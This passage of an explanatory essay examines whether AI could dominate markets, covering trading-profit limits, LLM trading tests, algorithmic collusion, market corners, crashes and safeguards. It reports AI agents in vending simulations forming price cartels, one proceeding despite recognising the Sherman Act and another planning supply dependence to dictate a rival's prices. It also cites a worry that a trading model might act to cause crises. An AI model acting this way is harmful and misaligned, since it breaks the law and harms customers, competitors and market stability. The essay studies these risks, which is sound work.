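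Rivals would reduce the profit further. If several firms had the same forecasts and each chose its order assuming the others would not change theirs, together they would trade more than the amount that maximizes their combined profit. In this model, two firms together make 86 percent of what one would make alone, five make 51 percent and ten make 29 percent. These figures are close to those from Cournot's model and much higher than the Effective Altruism Forum essay's rule would give.

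### The Medallion fund

Renaissance's Medallion fund is the best evidence that computers can find a lasting edge. The company, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, used statistical methods to search for patterns in prices. According to Zuckerman, the fund earned an average of 66 percent a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, or 39 percent after them, and made more than $100 billion in trading profits.

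Renaissance regularly paid Medallion's profits out to the fund's owners, mostly employees, instead of letting them accumulate. It closed the fund to new outside investors in 1993, later bought out the remaining ones, and for years kept the fund at about $10 billion. The most likely reason is that Medallion could not earn such high returns on much more money, since the owners would otherwise have had a strong incentive to leave their profits in. Renaissance also ran larger funds for outsiders that held shares for longer, and they did much worse. In 2020, Medallion gained about 76 percent while the largest of those funds lost about a fifth.

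The cap greatly reduces a fund's earnings over time. The table compares two funds that start with $10 billion and earn 66 percent a year. One reinvests everything and can grow without limit. The other stays at $10 billion and pays out $6.6 billion each year.

| After | No limit | Capped fund plus all payouts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $126 billion | $43 billion |
| 10 years | $1.6 trillion | $76 billion |
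| 20 years | $252 trillion | $142 billion |

Stories in which an AI trades its way to world domination usually assume the growth in the middle column, which would make the fund worth more than all the world's listed companies after 20 years. The right-hand column is closer to what Renaissance did. The owners of that fund could invest their payouts elsewhere, but at ordinary returns. Earning a tenth of world output in a year would take about 1,900 such funds, each making $6.6 billion with a different strategy.

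A better AI might find strategies that can absorb more money than Medallion's. Forecasting prices months ahead instead of days would help, because the AI could build up a position slowly, but it would also have to anticipate more events.

### News that does not yet exist

Prices move when investors learn something new, and some of that news does not exist when an AI has to make its forecast. For example, a judge may not have decided a case, or an earthquake may not have happened. A better AI can estimate the probabilities of such events more accurately, but it can't know the outcomes in advance. Other news exists before investors learn it, such as a company's unpublished sales figures for the past quarter. An AI might estimate these from card payments or satellite photographs of car parks. Trading on figures leaked by an employee would usually be illegal.

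*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) shows how much it matters to have news early. Wang tested a simple rule on US shares in 2026. The rule bought a share for a day after a headline reported better results than expected or a higher forecast, and bet against the share after worse results or a lower forecast. When he matched headlines with prices by date, the rule earned 0.32 percent a trade. When he let it trade only after each headline was published, it lost 0.067 percent a trade. Most of the false profit came from 178 headlines published after the market had closed, because the first test had traded on them at that day's closing price.

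Investors also respond quickly to news. In the 2026 prices, Wang found no measurable gain remaining an hour after a headline. An AI can read news faster than people and compete for the profit in the first seconds, but other computers are competing for it too.

*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tested whether AI agents could anticipate company results. Wang gave agents built on five models the information available before 598 earnings announcements, including recent headlines, rivals' results, bets against the share and trades by company insiders. A share moves 2.7 times as much on the day investors react to results as on an ordinary day, so a good forecast would be valuable. No agent did better than buying before every announcement.

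The agents did no better after bad news. When shares in one of the study's 56 companies had fallen by at least 3 percent, the agents had to decide whether the fall was too large and the shares were worth buying. One agent, built on Google's Gemini, bought after 96 percent of the falls. None of the agents chose better than a trader who bought after every fall.

### Why prices cannot reveal everything

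Other investors also look for information, and their trades put much of it into prices, which leaves less for an AI to find. In 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that prices can't contain all of it when research costs money. If they did, nobody could recover the cost of research by trading, so people would stop doing research and prices would no longer reflect what it had discovered.

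In their model, some traders pay to learn about a share's value, while others look only at its price. The price is an imperfect guide because the supply of shares varies at random. More traders do research until it is no longer worth the cost. At that point, the two groups do equally well, and:

(uncertainty after seeing only the price) ÷ (uncertainty after doing research) = e^(2ak)

Uncertainty means the variance of the share's future value, k is the cost of research, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718). If research is free, the ratio is 1 and the price reveals everything the researchers know. The more research costs, the more a trader can learn from it that the price doesn't reveal.

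This result implies that an AI's owner would profit at first. Suppose investment firms hire analysts at $1 million a year until the last analyst brings in $1 million of trading profit. An AI that does the same work for $10,000 would let its owner keep about $990,000. Once other firms had equally cheap AI, they would use more of it until the last unit of research earned only $10,000. Cheap research would make prices more accurate and leave less to earn from improving them further.

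The Yale economist Robert Shiller raised a different objection, according to VentureBeat. He said that people are irrational and that a successful AI would have to account for their unpredictable behavior. An AI could make money by predicting their mistakes, but it would also have to remain solvent while prices stayed wrong.

### Who would trade with a better-informed AI

Every trade needs someone on the other side. In 1982, the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey showed that private information alone may not be enough to produce a trade. Suppose everyone started with the same beliefs, has already made all the trades they want for other reasons, and knows that the others are rational. An AI offers $100 for a share. The owner realizes the AI would make this offer only if it expected the share to be worth more than $100, and refuses to sell. The same happens at any other price.

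People also trade for reasons other than having better information. A family sells shares to buy a house, a pension fund invests contributions, and an airline protects itself against higher fuel prices. Some people enjoy trading or overestimate their own skill. A better-informed trader can profit from these traders, but anyone who trades with it will try to limit their losses.

In a simplified version of a 1985 model by Milgrom and Lawrence Glosten, a share is worth either $99 or $101, with equal probability. Informed customers know the true value and buy only if it is $101. Everyone else buys or sells at random. A dealer sells the share at a price that just covers the expected losses to informed customers.

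If 10 percent of customers are informed, 55 percent of all customers buy when the share is worth $101 and 45 percent buy when it is worth $99. The average value of a share the dealer sells is therefore $100.10. If the dealer charges that, an informed buyer gains 90 cents. If half of the customers are informed, the price rises to $100.50 and the gain falls to 50 cents. As the informed share of customers nears 100 percent, the price approaches $101 and the gain approaches zero.

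For every 100 customers, informed traders make $9 in total if they are a tenth of the customers, $25 if they are half, and $9 again if they are nine-tenths. An AI would therefore earn the most by limiting its share of trading. In practice, its profit would peak at a smaller share than this model suggests, because customers who lose 50 cents on each trade would trade less often.

An AI could conceal its identity by trading through brokers, since exchanges don't usually show who placed an order. This would help it trade with a bank that might otherwise refuse a customer who always wins. But the AI's buying would still raise the price, and other traders would still notice their losses, as the investment firms do in Tegmark's story.

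### The Alpha Arena contests

The limits above would apply even to an excellent AI trader. Tests of existing models measure whether they have any edge. The best-known test is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In its first season, in October and November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for 17 days. They could see prices and orders but not news. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22 percent and DeepSeek's model 5 percent.

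The other four models lost 31 to 63 percent, according to Sina. The final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* imply losses of 42 to 59 percent. The models could borrow up to 20 times their own money, so small price movements could produce large gains or losses.

Later that November, Nof1 began a larger test with eight models and four two-week contests. It gave each model $10,000 per contest, or $320,000 across all models and contests. One contest was a baseline with no special rules, one required strict limits on losses, one let the models see their rivals' results, and one encouraged heavy borrowing. The models traded digital tokens that followed the Nasdaq index and the share prices of six technology companies, including Nvidia and Tesla.

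According to Business Standard, only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of the money. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that Grok 4.20 had made money in all four contests and gained 12 percent on average, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. The other seven models therefore had two profitable results out of 28.

Grok's strong record could reflect a single lucky view of the market, because all four contests covered the same two weeks and much the same assets. Grok also traded less, and frequent trading is expensive. In the contest where models could see their rivals' results, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. Qwen had won the first season with only 43 trades, so a model that traded cautiously in one contest did not necessarily do so in the next.

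Luck is hard to rule out in such a short test. Suppose a trader's skill earns 0.1 percent a day more than the market, or about 25 percent a year, while luck adds or subtracts about 2 percent on a typical day. Over ten trading days, luck would typically shift the trader's average daily result by about 0.6 percent, six times the advantage from skill. The advantage would be twice the typical error from luck only after 1,600 trading days, or more than six years.

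Other contests have produced similar results. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, compared 11 of them. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model did so in only two.

### The Tsinghua study

A test on past prices can cover years instead of weeks. In *From Knowing to Doing*, a study led from Tsinghua University, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1 million yuan each to invest in 300 large Chinese companies. The test covered 548 trading days, from January 1, 2024 to April 10, 2026. The researchers replaced company names and dates with codes, and gave the models only prices, trading volumes and measures calculated from them.

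Five of the ten models beat the index of the 300 companies, which rose 37 percent. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus gained 85 percent, GPT-5.5 61 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 59 percent. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 lost 24 percent.

The researchers then asked how much of each return came from choosing the right companies. For each day, they estimated how much shares rose overall and how much extra return came from particular styles, such as buying shares that had recently risen or whose prices varied a lot. From each return, they subtracted what any portfolio with the same styles would have earned, which left the model's stock-picking alpha.

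| Model | From the general rise in shares | From styles | From stock-picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0% | +16.6% | +0.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8% | +29.2% | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | +40.0% | +11.8% | −14.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | +32.1% | +22.0% | −77.8% |

These are averages over several runs, so they don't add up to the median returns above. Nine of the ten models had negative stock-picking alpha, and Claude's was barely above zero. The models that beat the index did so by holding kinds of shares that happened to do well, not by finding the best companies among them. The four worst stock-pickers also traded the most.

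The study's design kept the language models from using much of what they are good at. They had no company accounts or news to read, and they couldn't reason about the businesses because they couldn't identify them. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the models have no special talent for reading price charts than that they can't analyze companies.

### Tests with newer models and real money

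Wang's November study of trading agents did include news. He ran six models 91 times on 56 large US companies in three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. The agents decided once a week, received only headlines published before each decision, and paid realistic trading costs. The newest model was Claude Haiku 5.5, whose training data ended in June 2026.

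None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to 0.1 percent. Haiku 5.5 gained 2.4 percent in the 2026 test, while a fund that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies gained 12.1 percent. A simple rule that bought shares whose prices were already rising earned 19 percent, more than any of the models.

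Five of the six models tended to buy companies with positive headlines, but these headlines did not predict the following week's return. When Wang paired each company with another company's headlines in one experiment, the agents' returns changed too little to distinguish from chance. The agents also timed the market poorly in 2020, cutting shares from 69 percent of their money at the peak to 14 percent at the bottom and missing much of the recovery.

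Wang tested small and medium-sized models, not the largest ones, such as GPT-6 Astra. Newer large models have done well in related work. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Astra on a test of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. But a model can write a good research report without finding anything the market has missed.

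People have also given AI agents real money on a much larger scale than Alpha Arena did. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts, each managed by an agent built on a Qwen model, that traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days in February and March. Between June and August, a second group traded cryptocurrency derivatives, mostly with simulated money. Neither group could predict prices better than the market, and the second lost money.

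### Leakage from training data

Tests on past data are prone to leakage, also called look-ahead bias, which tests with live prices avoid. For example, the training data of a model trained in 2026 covers the crash of 2020 and which companies recovered. If the model is told to trade as if it were 2020, it may use that information even if the instructions forbid it.

Wang measured how much GPT-5.6 Luna had memorized about past share prices by asking it, without providing market data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It named the correct direction 75 percent of the time, whereas always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53 percent of the time.

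He found a similar effect in his study of earnings announcements. Given only a company's stock symbol and the dates, Luna correctly predicted the market's reaction to 59.2 percent of announcements before the end of its training data and 53.3 percent of those after it. An agent built on Gemini made 0.33 percent per announcement when it knew the company's name and the event came before the end of its training data, but it lost 0.26 percent on later events. Someone who tested the agent only on the earlier events could easily have mistaken its memory for skill.

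Hiding company names helps prevent a model from relying on what it learned about those companies in training. In one check by Zhu and colleagues, a model that saw the real stock symbols recommended a company as a "defensive blue-chip," although the data contained only numbers. When the researchers hid the symbols and gave it the same numbers, it declined to trade in all 25 cases. They also asked ten models to identify the disguised companies, and the best was right only about 10 percent of the time, even with five guesses.

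### Bridgewater's document test

Investment firms use language models mostly to read and sort information, while people still make the trades. Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge fund companies, and the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab tested models on six tasks of this kind, such as deciding whether an article would matter to an investor or whether a central bank document pointed to a change in interest rates.

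With simple instructions, the leading models were right about half the time, according to The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*. Instructions written by experts raised their accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2 percent. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies the best model as GPT-5.5. None reached the 80 percent that the researchers wanted before they would rely on a model.

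The researchers then trained an open-weight Qwen model on examples labeled with the help of Bridgewater's investors. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, cheaper workers labeled the documents first to save the experts' time, and a model learned from the workers' answers. The experts checked only the examples on which the model and the workers disagreed. The final model was right 84.7 percent of the time on documents it had not seen, and cost about one-fourteenth as much to run as the best of the leading models.

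Both companies sell products or services that benefit from this result, and no outsider has repeated the test. The test also measures agreement with Bridgewater's investors, not whether their judgments make money. Still, the result suggests that investment firms have useful knowledge that AI developers can't train on. A developer that wanted to trade might have to buy that knowledge or hire people who have it.

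### What a well-equipped laboratory could do

Public contests are weak evidence of what a leading AI laboratory could achieve with a serious trading business. Contestants typically use a general-purpose model, public information and a small account. A laboratory could buy private data, connect directly to exchanges, train models on decades of prices and spread its money over thousands of small trades. DeepMind had begun to explore this with its DeepTick project. Moran told Business Standard that even the agents in the public contests should perform better inside a top hedge fund.

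A laboratory could also have an AI do the work of Renaissance's researchers, finding patterns and writing and testing trading programs, instead of asking a chatbot which shares to buy. In the Tsinghua study, a specialized forecasting program gained 87 percent, slightly more than the best language model, and its portfolio fell by at most 7 percent from a peak, compared with 24 percent for that model's. A language model that improved such programs could be valuable even if it chose shares poorly itself, but none of these tests measured whether a model could improve them.

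Successful traders also have good reason to avoid public tests. Alexander Izydorczyk, former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, said that no AI trading program he follows has shown a lasting edge. He added that once such programs start to work, their owners will keep quiet for a while. The public record may therefore miss a modest success, though a very large one would be harder to hide, since other firms would notice their losses and a company's accounts might show the income.

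A lab that matched Medallion would earn about $6.6 billion a year, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. But most of the trading income would be profit, whereas Anthropic had an operating loss in that quarter.

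## Rigging markets: manipulation, collusion and cornering

A trader who cannot forecast prices better than others can still make money by changing them. Some mislead other investors with false news or with orders they intend to cancel. Others gain control of a commodity that people have promised to deliver. Sellers can also collude to keep prices high, and AI systems have done this in experiments without anyone telling them to.

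False news usually moves prices only briefly. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value and recovered within minutes, after the agency denied the story. An AI could produce such stories cheaply, but if they became common, investors would have more reason to wait for confirmation before trading.

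### How a corner works

A futures contract is a promise to trade something at a fixed price on a later date. Many people who sell silver futures don't own the silver. They expect to buy their contracts back before the delivery date, or to buy the metal when they need it.

A trader who corners a market takes advantage of this. Suppose warehouses hold 100 tonnes of a metal. One trader owns 90 tonnes and also holds contracts that oblige other people to deliver another 50 to the trader. They can find at most 10 tonnes elsewhere. For the other 40, they have to buy metal from the trader or pay to cancel the contracts, so the trader can demand almost any price.

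Corners usually collapse because the high price brings more metal to market. Households sell their silverware, mines produce more, and manufacturers use less. To keep the price up, the trader has to buy the extra metal, often with borrowed money. The trader eventually has to sell the hoard, which pushes the price down. A corner is profitable only if the trader makes more from the contracts than they lose on the hoard.

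### The Hunt brothers

Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, tried to corner the silver market. By the end of 1979, they and a company connected with them controlled about 195 million troy ounces. The price of silver rose from less than $10 an ounce before August to $34.45 on December 31, when their position was worth about $6.7 billion. It passed $50 in January 1980.

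The exchanges then raised margin requirements (the deposits traders must keep with their brokers), limited how many contracts one trader could hold, and for a time let traders close existing positions but not open new ones. The Hunts could no longer support the price by buying more futures. They complained that some of the exchange officials who made these rules had bet on a lower price.

As silver fell, the Hunts' brokers demanded more cash and collateral, and the brothers could not meet all the demands. On March 27, silver closed at $10.80 an ounce. At that price, 195 million ounces would have been worth about $2.1 billion. Banks lent the family $1.1 billion to settle its debts, partly because people feared its brokers would fail. In 1988, a jury found the brothers liable for conspiring to corner the market, and Minpeco, a Peruvian state-owned mineral company, won more than $130 million.

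An AI's owner with plenty of cash could meet the demands for collateral that ruined the Hunts, but could not stop an exchange from changing its rules. The prize was also small, since even at $50 an ounce the Hunts' silver would have been worth less than 0.1 percent of annual world output at the time.

Secrecy can keep a scheme going longer. Yasuo Hamanaka, chief copper trader at the Japanese company Sumitomo, made unauthorized trades for about ten years and tried to corner the world copper market. Sumitomo found out in 1996 and announced losses of $1.8 billion, which later grew.

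### Algorithms that learn to charge high prices

Sellers can keep prices high without buying up the supply if none of them undercuts the others. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) started much of the current debate about whether algorithms can learn to do this. In its main simulation, two programs sold similar products and repeatedly set their prices at the same time. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

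Each program used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. It kept a table of scores that estimated how profitable each price would be, given the prices both sellers had charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 pairs of previous prices and 3,375 scores. After each round, the program updated one of them:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score available next round)

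Here α is the weight given to the latest result, and δ is the weight given to future profit relative to present profit (0.95 in the main simulation). The programs chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on their scores.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by how far profits rose from the competitive level toward the level that a single monopolist would choose:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

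Δ measures collusion on a scale from 0 percent (full competition) to 100 percent (perfect collusion). It averaged 85 percent with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. In early experiments with human sellers, groups of four or more almost never colluded without communicating.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that cutting their price would raise their profits. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and the two usually returned to their old prices after five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, this short price war made the original cut unprofitable.

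The programs behaved much more competitively when they could not use such punishments. Δ was only 16 percent when they valued future profit much less (δ = 0.35) and was also low when they had no memory of past prices.

### Collusion among AI traders

Traders with the same forecasts can collude by trading less. When they compete, their combined orders move the price so far that together they earn less than a single firm would. If each placed a smaller order, together they could earn as much as that firm.

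The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that simulated traders could learn to collude without any agreement or communication, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). The traders, which learned by trial and error, responded less to their private information than they would have under competition, and made more profit. Prices became less informative and the market less liquid, which makes trading more expensive for others.

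In some of these markets, the threat of punishment sustained collusion, as it did in the pricing experiment. This worked only when prices were not too efficient and the informed traders' advantage was not too large. In other markets, the programs all made the same learning mistake, which the economists called "artificial stupidity." For example, a program that loses money on a large order through bad luck may stop placing large orders, even if they are profitable on average. If every program makes this mistake, they all trade less and all profit.

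Collusion does not remove the limit on trading profits. Even if AI traders cooperated perfectly, they would together earn only as much as a single firm with the same forecasts.

### How well the results apply to real markets

Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle down under one typical setting. That would take a shop more than 2,300 years if it changed its prices once a day, or about 20 months if it changed them once a minute. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but its real competitors might behave differently from the simulated ones.

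Research cited in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) suggests that some apparent collusion occurs because crude programs explore too few alternatives, in which case better programs would compete. But *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) found that more advanced programs, which used neural networks instead of a table of scores, could also learn to charge high prices without being instructed to. Researchers still disagree about how readily collusion would emerge outside a laboratory.

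Changing conditions weaken collusion but don't always stop it. When Calvano and colleagues made demand vary at random, Δ fell from 85 percent to 80 percent, or to 70 percent with larger variations. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that stability also depends on the timing of price changes and on what sellers can observe, since a program can't punish a discount it doesn't detect.

Sellers may not need similar programs. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) describes how one seller can exploit patterns in its competitors' pricing algorithms to raise every seller's profits, which gives the competitors little reason to object.

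The best-known evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms, and not until about a year later. The delay fits the idea that the algorithms had to learn. But the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used algorithms, because the companies did not disclose this.

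Language models may not need this long period of learning, because their training data already describes cartels. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post about simulated auctions, every model tested used a message channel to agree on minimum prices, although each auction lasted only eight rounds.

### Price-fixing in simulated vending businesses

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, has seen similar behavior in longer simulations. In its Vending-Bench 2 test, a model starts with $500, runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and is scored only on its final bank balance. In a competitive version called Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

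Futurism reported that in an early Arena test, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than earlier models but was also worse at running its business.

Price-fixing became more common again with the next model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In one Vending-Bench run, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

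In July, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in the same Arena. Each model knew that its competitors were AI systems but not which ones. Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. It later proposed setting minimum prices and dividing up the products anyway, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

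The cartels were unstable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi in the July 24 round. Opus 5 broke the most truces overall but did not win that round, though one round is too few to show whether breaking truces raises profits.

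These simulations involve a few sellers, imaginary customers and a score that rewards only money. A real company could give its model other instructions and read its emails. Those emails would give prosecutors ordinary evidence of an agreement, whereas the programs in the pricing experiment did not communicate and would leave no such evidence. The Andon Labs results therefore show that models will try to fix prices when profit is the goal, but not that they could keep a cartel going in a real market. If a cartel did last, its profits would go to several companies.

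### How similar models can sell together

Traders can move prices together without intending to. If many funds use similar models to choose shares, one fund's sales lower the price and may lead the others to sell too. Funds that have borrowed money may then have to sell still more to repay it. In August 2007, several hedge funds with similar statistical strategies lost heavily within a few days, while the overall market moved much less.

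Fast programs can compress such a fall into minutes. On May 6, 2010, a large mutual fund company began selling about $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures. According to US regulators, its program was set to make up 9 percent of trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

Other traders withdrew, and buyers became scarce. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, but it recovered most of the loss by the end of the day. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, which had cost about $40, briefly sold for one cent. The futures price began to recover after the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds.

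Simple programs were enough to cause the flash crash. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that more advanced AI could lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions, especially if they relied on the same few models or data. In IMF research, market participants named herding and market concentration as the top risk of generative AI in capital markets. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial regulators, pointed out that AI could also make positions less similar by helping investment managers offer more customized portfolios.

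Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that AI agents could worsen a crisis if they all responded to the same events in the same way. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that the Bank was working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to find out whether agents would do this. Breeden (2026) told a parliamentary committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that this work might also explore how to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

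Few financial firms give AI that much freedom yet. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October. In it, 80 percent of respondents used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 22 percent used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 percent used agents with broad autonomy. These are percentages of firms, so they don't show how much trading such agents do.

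### Breaking a market and owning it

The flash crash briefly wiped out about $1 trillion in share value, but nobody gained that much. Most shareholders did nothing and still owned the same shares when prices recovered. US authorities later charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with misleading the market by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. They calculated that he made about $879,000 that day. People still dispute how much he contributed to the crash.

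A trader can profit from a crash by betting on it in advance, which requires a solvent counterparty, or by buying shares cheaply during it from people who are willing or forced to sell. The world's listed companies are worth well over $100 trillion, so buying them all would still cost more than $50 trillion after a 50 percent fall.

More worryingly, the Bank of England has raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that it earns more during a crisis and act to make one more likely. A state could also want to damage another country's markets without making money from it. The model or the state could do great harm this way, but it would not own the market afterward.

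### Whether the safeguards work against fast machines

Exchanges and governments have several defenses against manipulation and sudden crashes. The fastest ones do not require anyone to prove what a trader intended.

| Safeguard | Does it depend on human speed? | Does it require proof of intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Position limits | No, once the limits are set | No |
| Trading halts | No, computers can trigger them | No |
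| Cancelled trades | Partly, since officials may review trades afterward | No |
| Surveillance | Computers flag trades, but people investigate | No, but it may supply the proof |
| Manipulation law | Yes, and cases can take years | Often |

Position limits are most useful against corners, because they stop a trader from accumulating enough contracts to control the market. In 1980, the exchanges tightened their limits after the Hunts had already built their position. A trader can try to evade a limit by using several accounts, so the exchange has to work out which accounts belong to the same trader. This would be harder if an AI used thousands of invented names.

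Since the flash crash, US exchanges have tightened their automatic halts. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 during most of the trading day stops share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. A halt gives people time to check the news and raise money, but it can't make them want to buy. Many cryptocurrency exchanges have no such market-wide halt.

Breeden has suggested that regulators may need "kill switches" for markets where AI agents trade. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* quotes her as saying that relying on a person to oversee every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic." A computer would have to trigger the switch for it to work quickly enough.

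Exchanges can take away profits made at absurd prices by cancelling the trades. After the flash crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those just before the fall, including purchases of Accenture at one cent. But they let trades at 50 percent below the earlier prices stand. An AI that avoided extreme prices could keep its gains unless a regulator or court took them away later.

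Surveillance systems can scan far more orders than people can, but investigations remain slow. Sarao was arrested in 2015, five years after the crash, and pleaded guilty in 2016. Algorithms give investigators one advantage because they can sometimes be tested. Calvano and colleagues could force a price cut and watch how the algorithms responded, and a regulator with a copy of a company's program could do the same.

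Manipulation law is harder to apply to machines. The main US ban on manipulating share prices by trading applies only if the trader meant to induce others to buy or sell. European rules also cover trading that gives false or misleading signals, even without proof of intent. Competition law usually targets explicit agreements, so it covers the vending-machine cartels much better than programs that learn to keep prices high without communicating.

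Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, proposed avoiding the problem of intent by holding managers responsible for any harm caused by the trading algorithms they use. He made the proposal in a 2024 speech giving his personal views, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. A manager who chose a complex algorithm over a simpler one would be responsible for problems caused by the difference between them. Hall also wanted every algorithm to have internal limits and a person able to switch it off. In November 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude and make markets less stable (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

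## Whether one firm or country could outgrow the rest of the world

The owner of an advanced AI could dominate the world economy without beating or rigging the financial markets, if its output grew so much faster than everyone else's that the rest became insignificant. Tom Davidson examined this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. It was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson mainly considers the United States and China, and argues that either could gain a decisive strategic advantage by outgrowing the rest of the world, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

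### Why a lead could widen

When two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. If the US economy is eight times as large as Britain's and both double every 30 years, it will still be eight times as large a century later. The larger economy has to grow at a faster rate for that ratio to increase.

Davidson argues that AGI, combined with robots, could greatly accelerate economic growth. A country can now invest its income in more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers to run them, so each extra machine adds less than the last. If AI and robots could do every job, the country could also spend its income on more labor, which would produce more income and then more labor. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews several versions of this argument. In one, better technology means that doubling all the inputs more than doubles output,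 so growth speeds up as the economy expands. The review also considers possible obstacles, including tasks that are hard to automate, regulation, and customers who prefer things made by people. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect a large acceleration.

He illustrates accelerating growth with this formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is the number of years, and k sets how strongly growth depends on size. The economy's percentage growth rate at any moment is k times its current size, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

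Suppose the leader starts at 60, the follower starts at 40, and k is 0.0002. At first the leader grows by 1.2 percent a year and the follower by 0.8 percent.

| Years | Leader | Follower | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 40 | 115 | 59 | 66% |
| 60 | 214 | 77 | 74% |
| 80 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The follower takes the same path as the leader, about 42 years later. The same delay produces a much larger gap in output once growth is fast. In Davidson's own example, an economy that is 50 percent larger than another is 14 years ahead if both grow by 3 percent a year. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the follower's.

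The formula cannot hold forever, because it makes the leader's output infinite after 83 years and four months. A real economy would run short of land, energy or new ideas before then. The leader's final share therefore depends on how long growth keeps accelerating, and followers might catch up once it stops accelerating.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

The calculation treats each country as a closed economy, but countries that trade help one another grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while the other countries kept trading with one another, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson accepts this objection and concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

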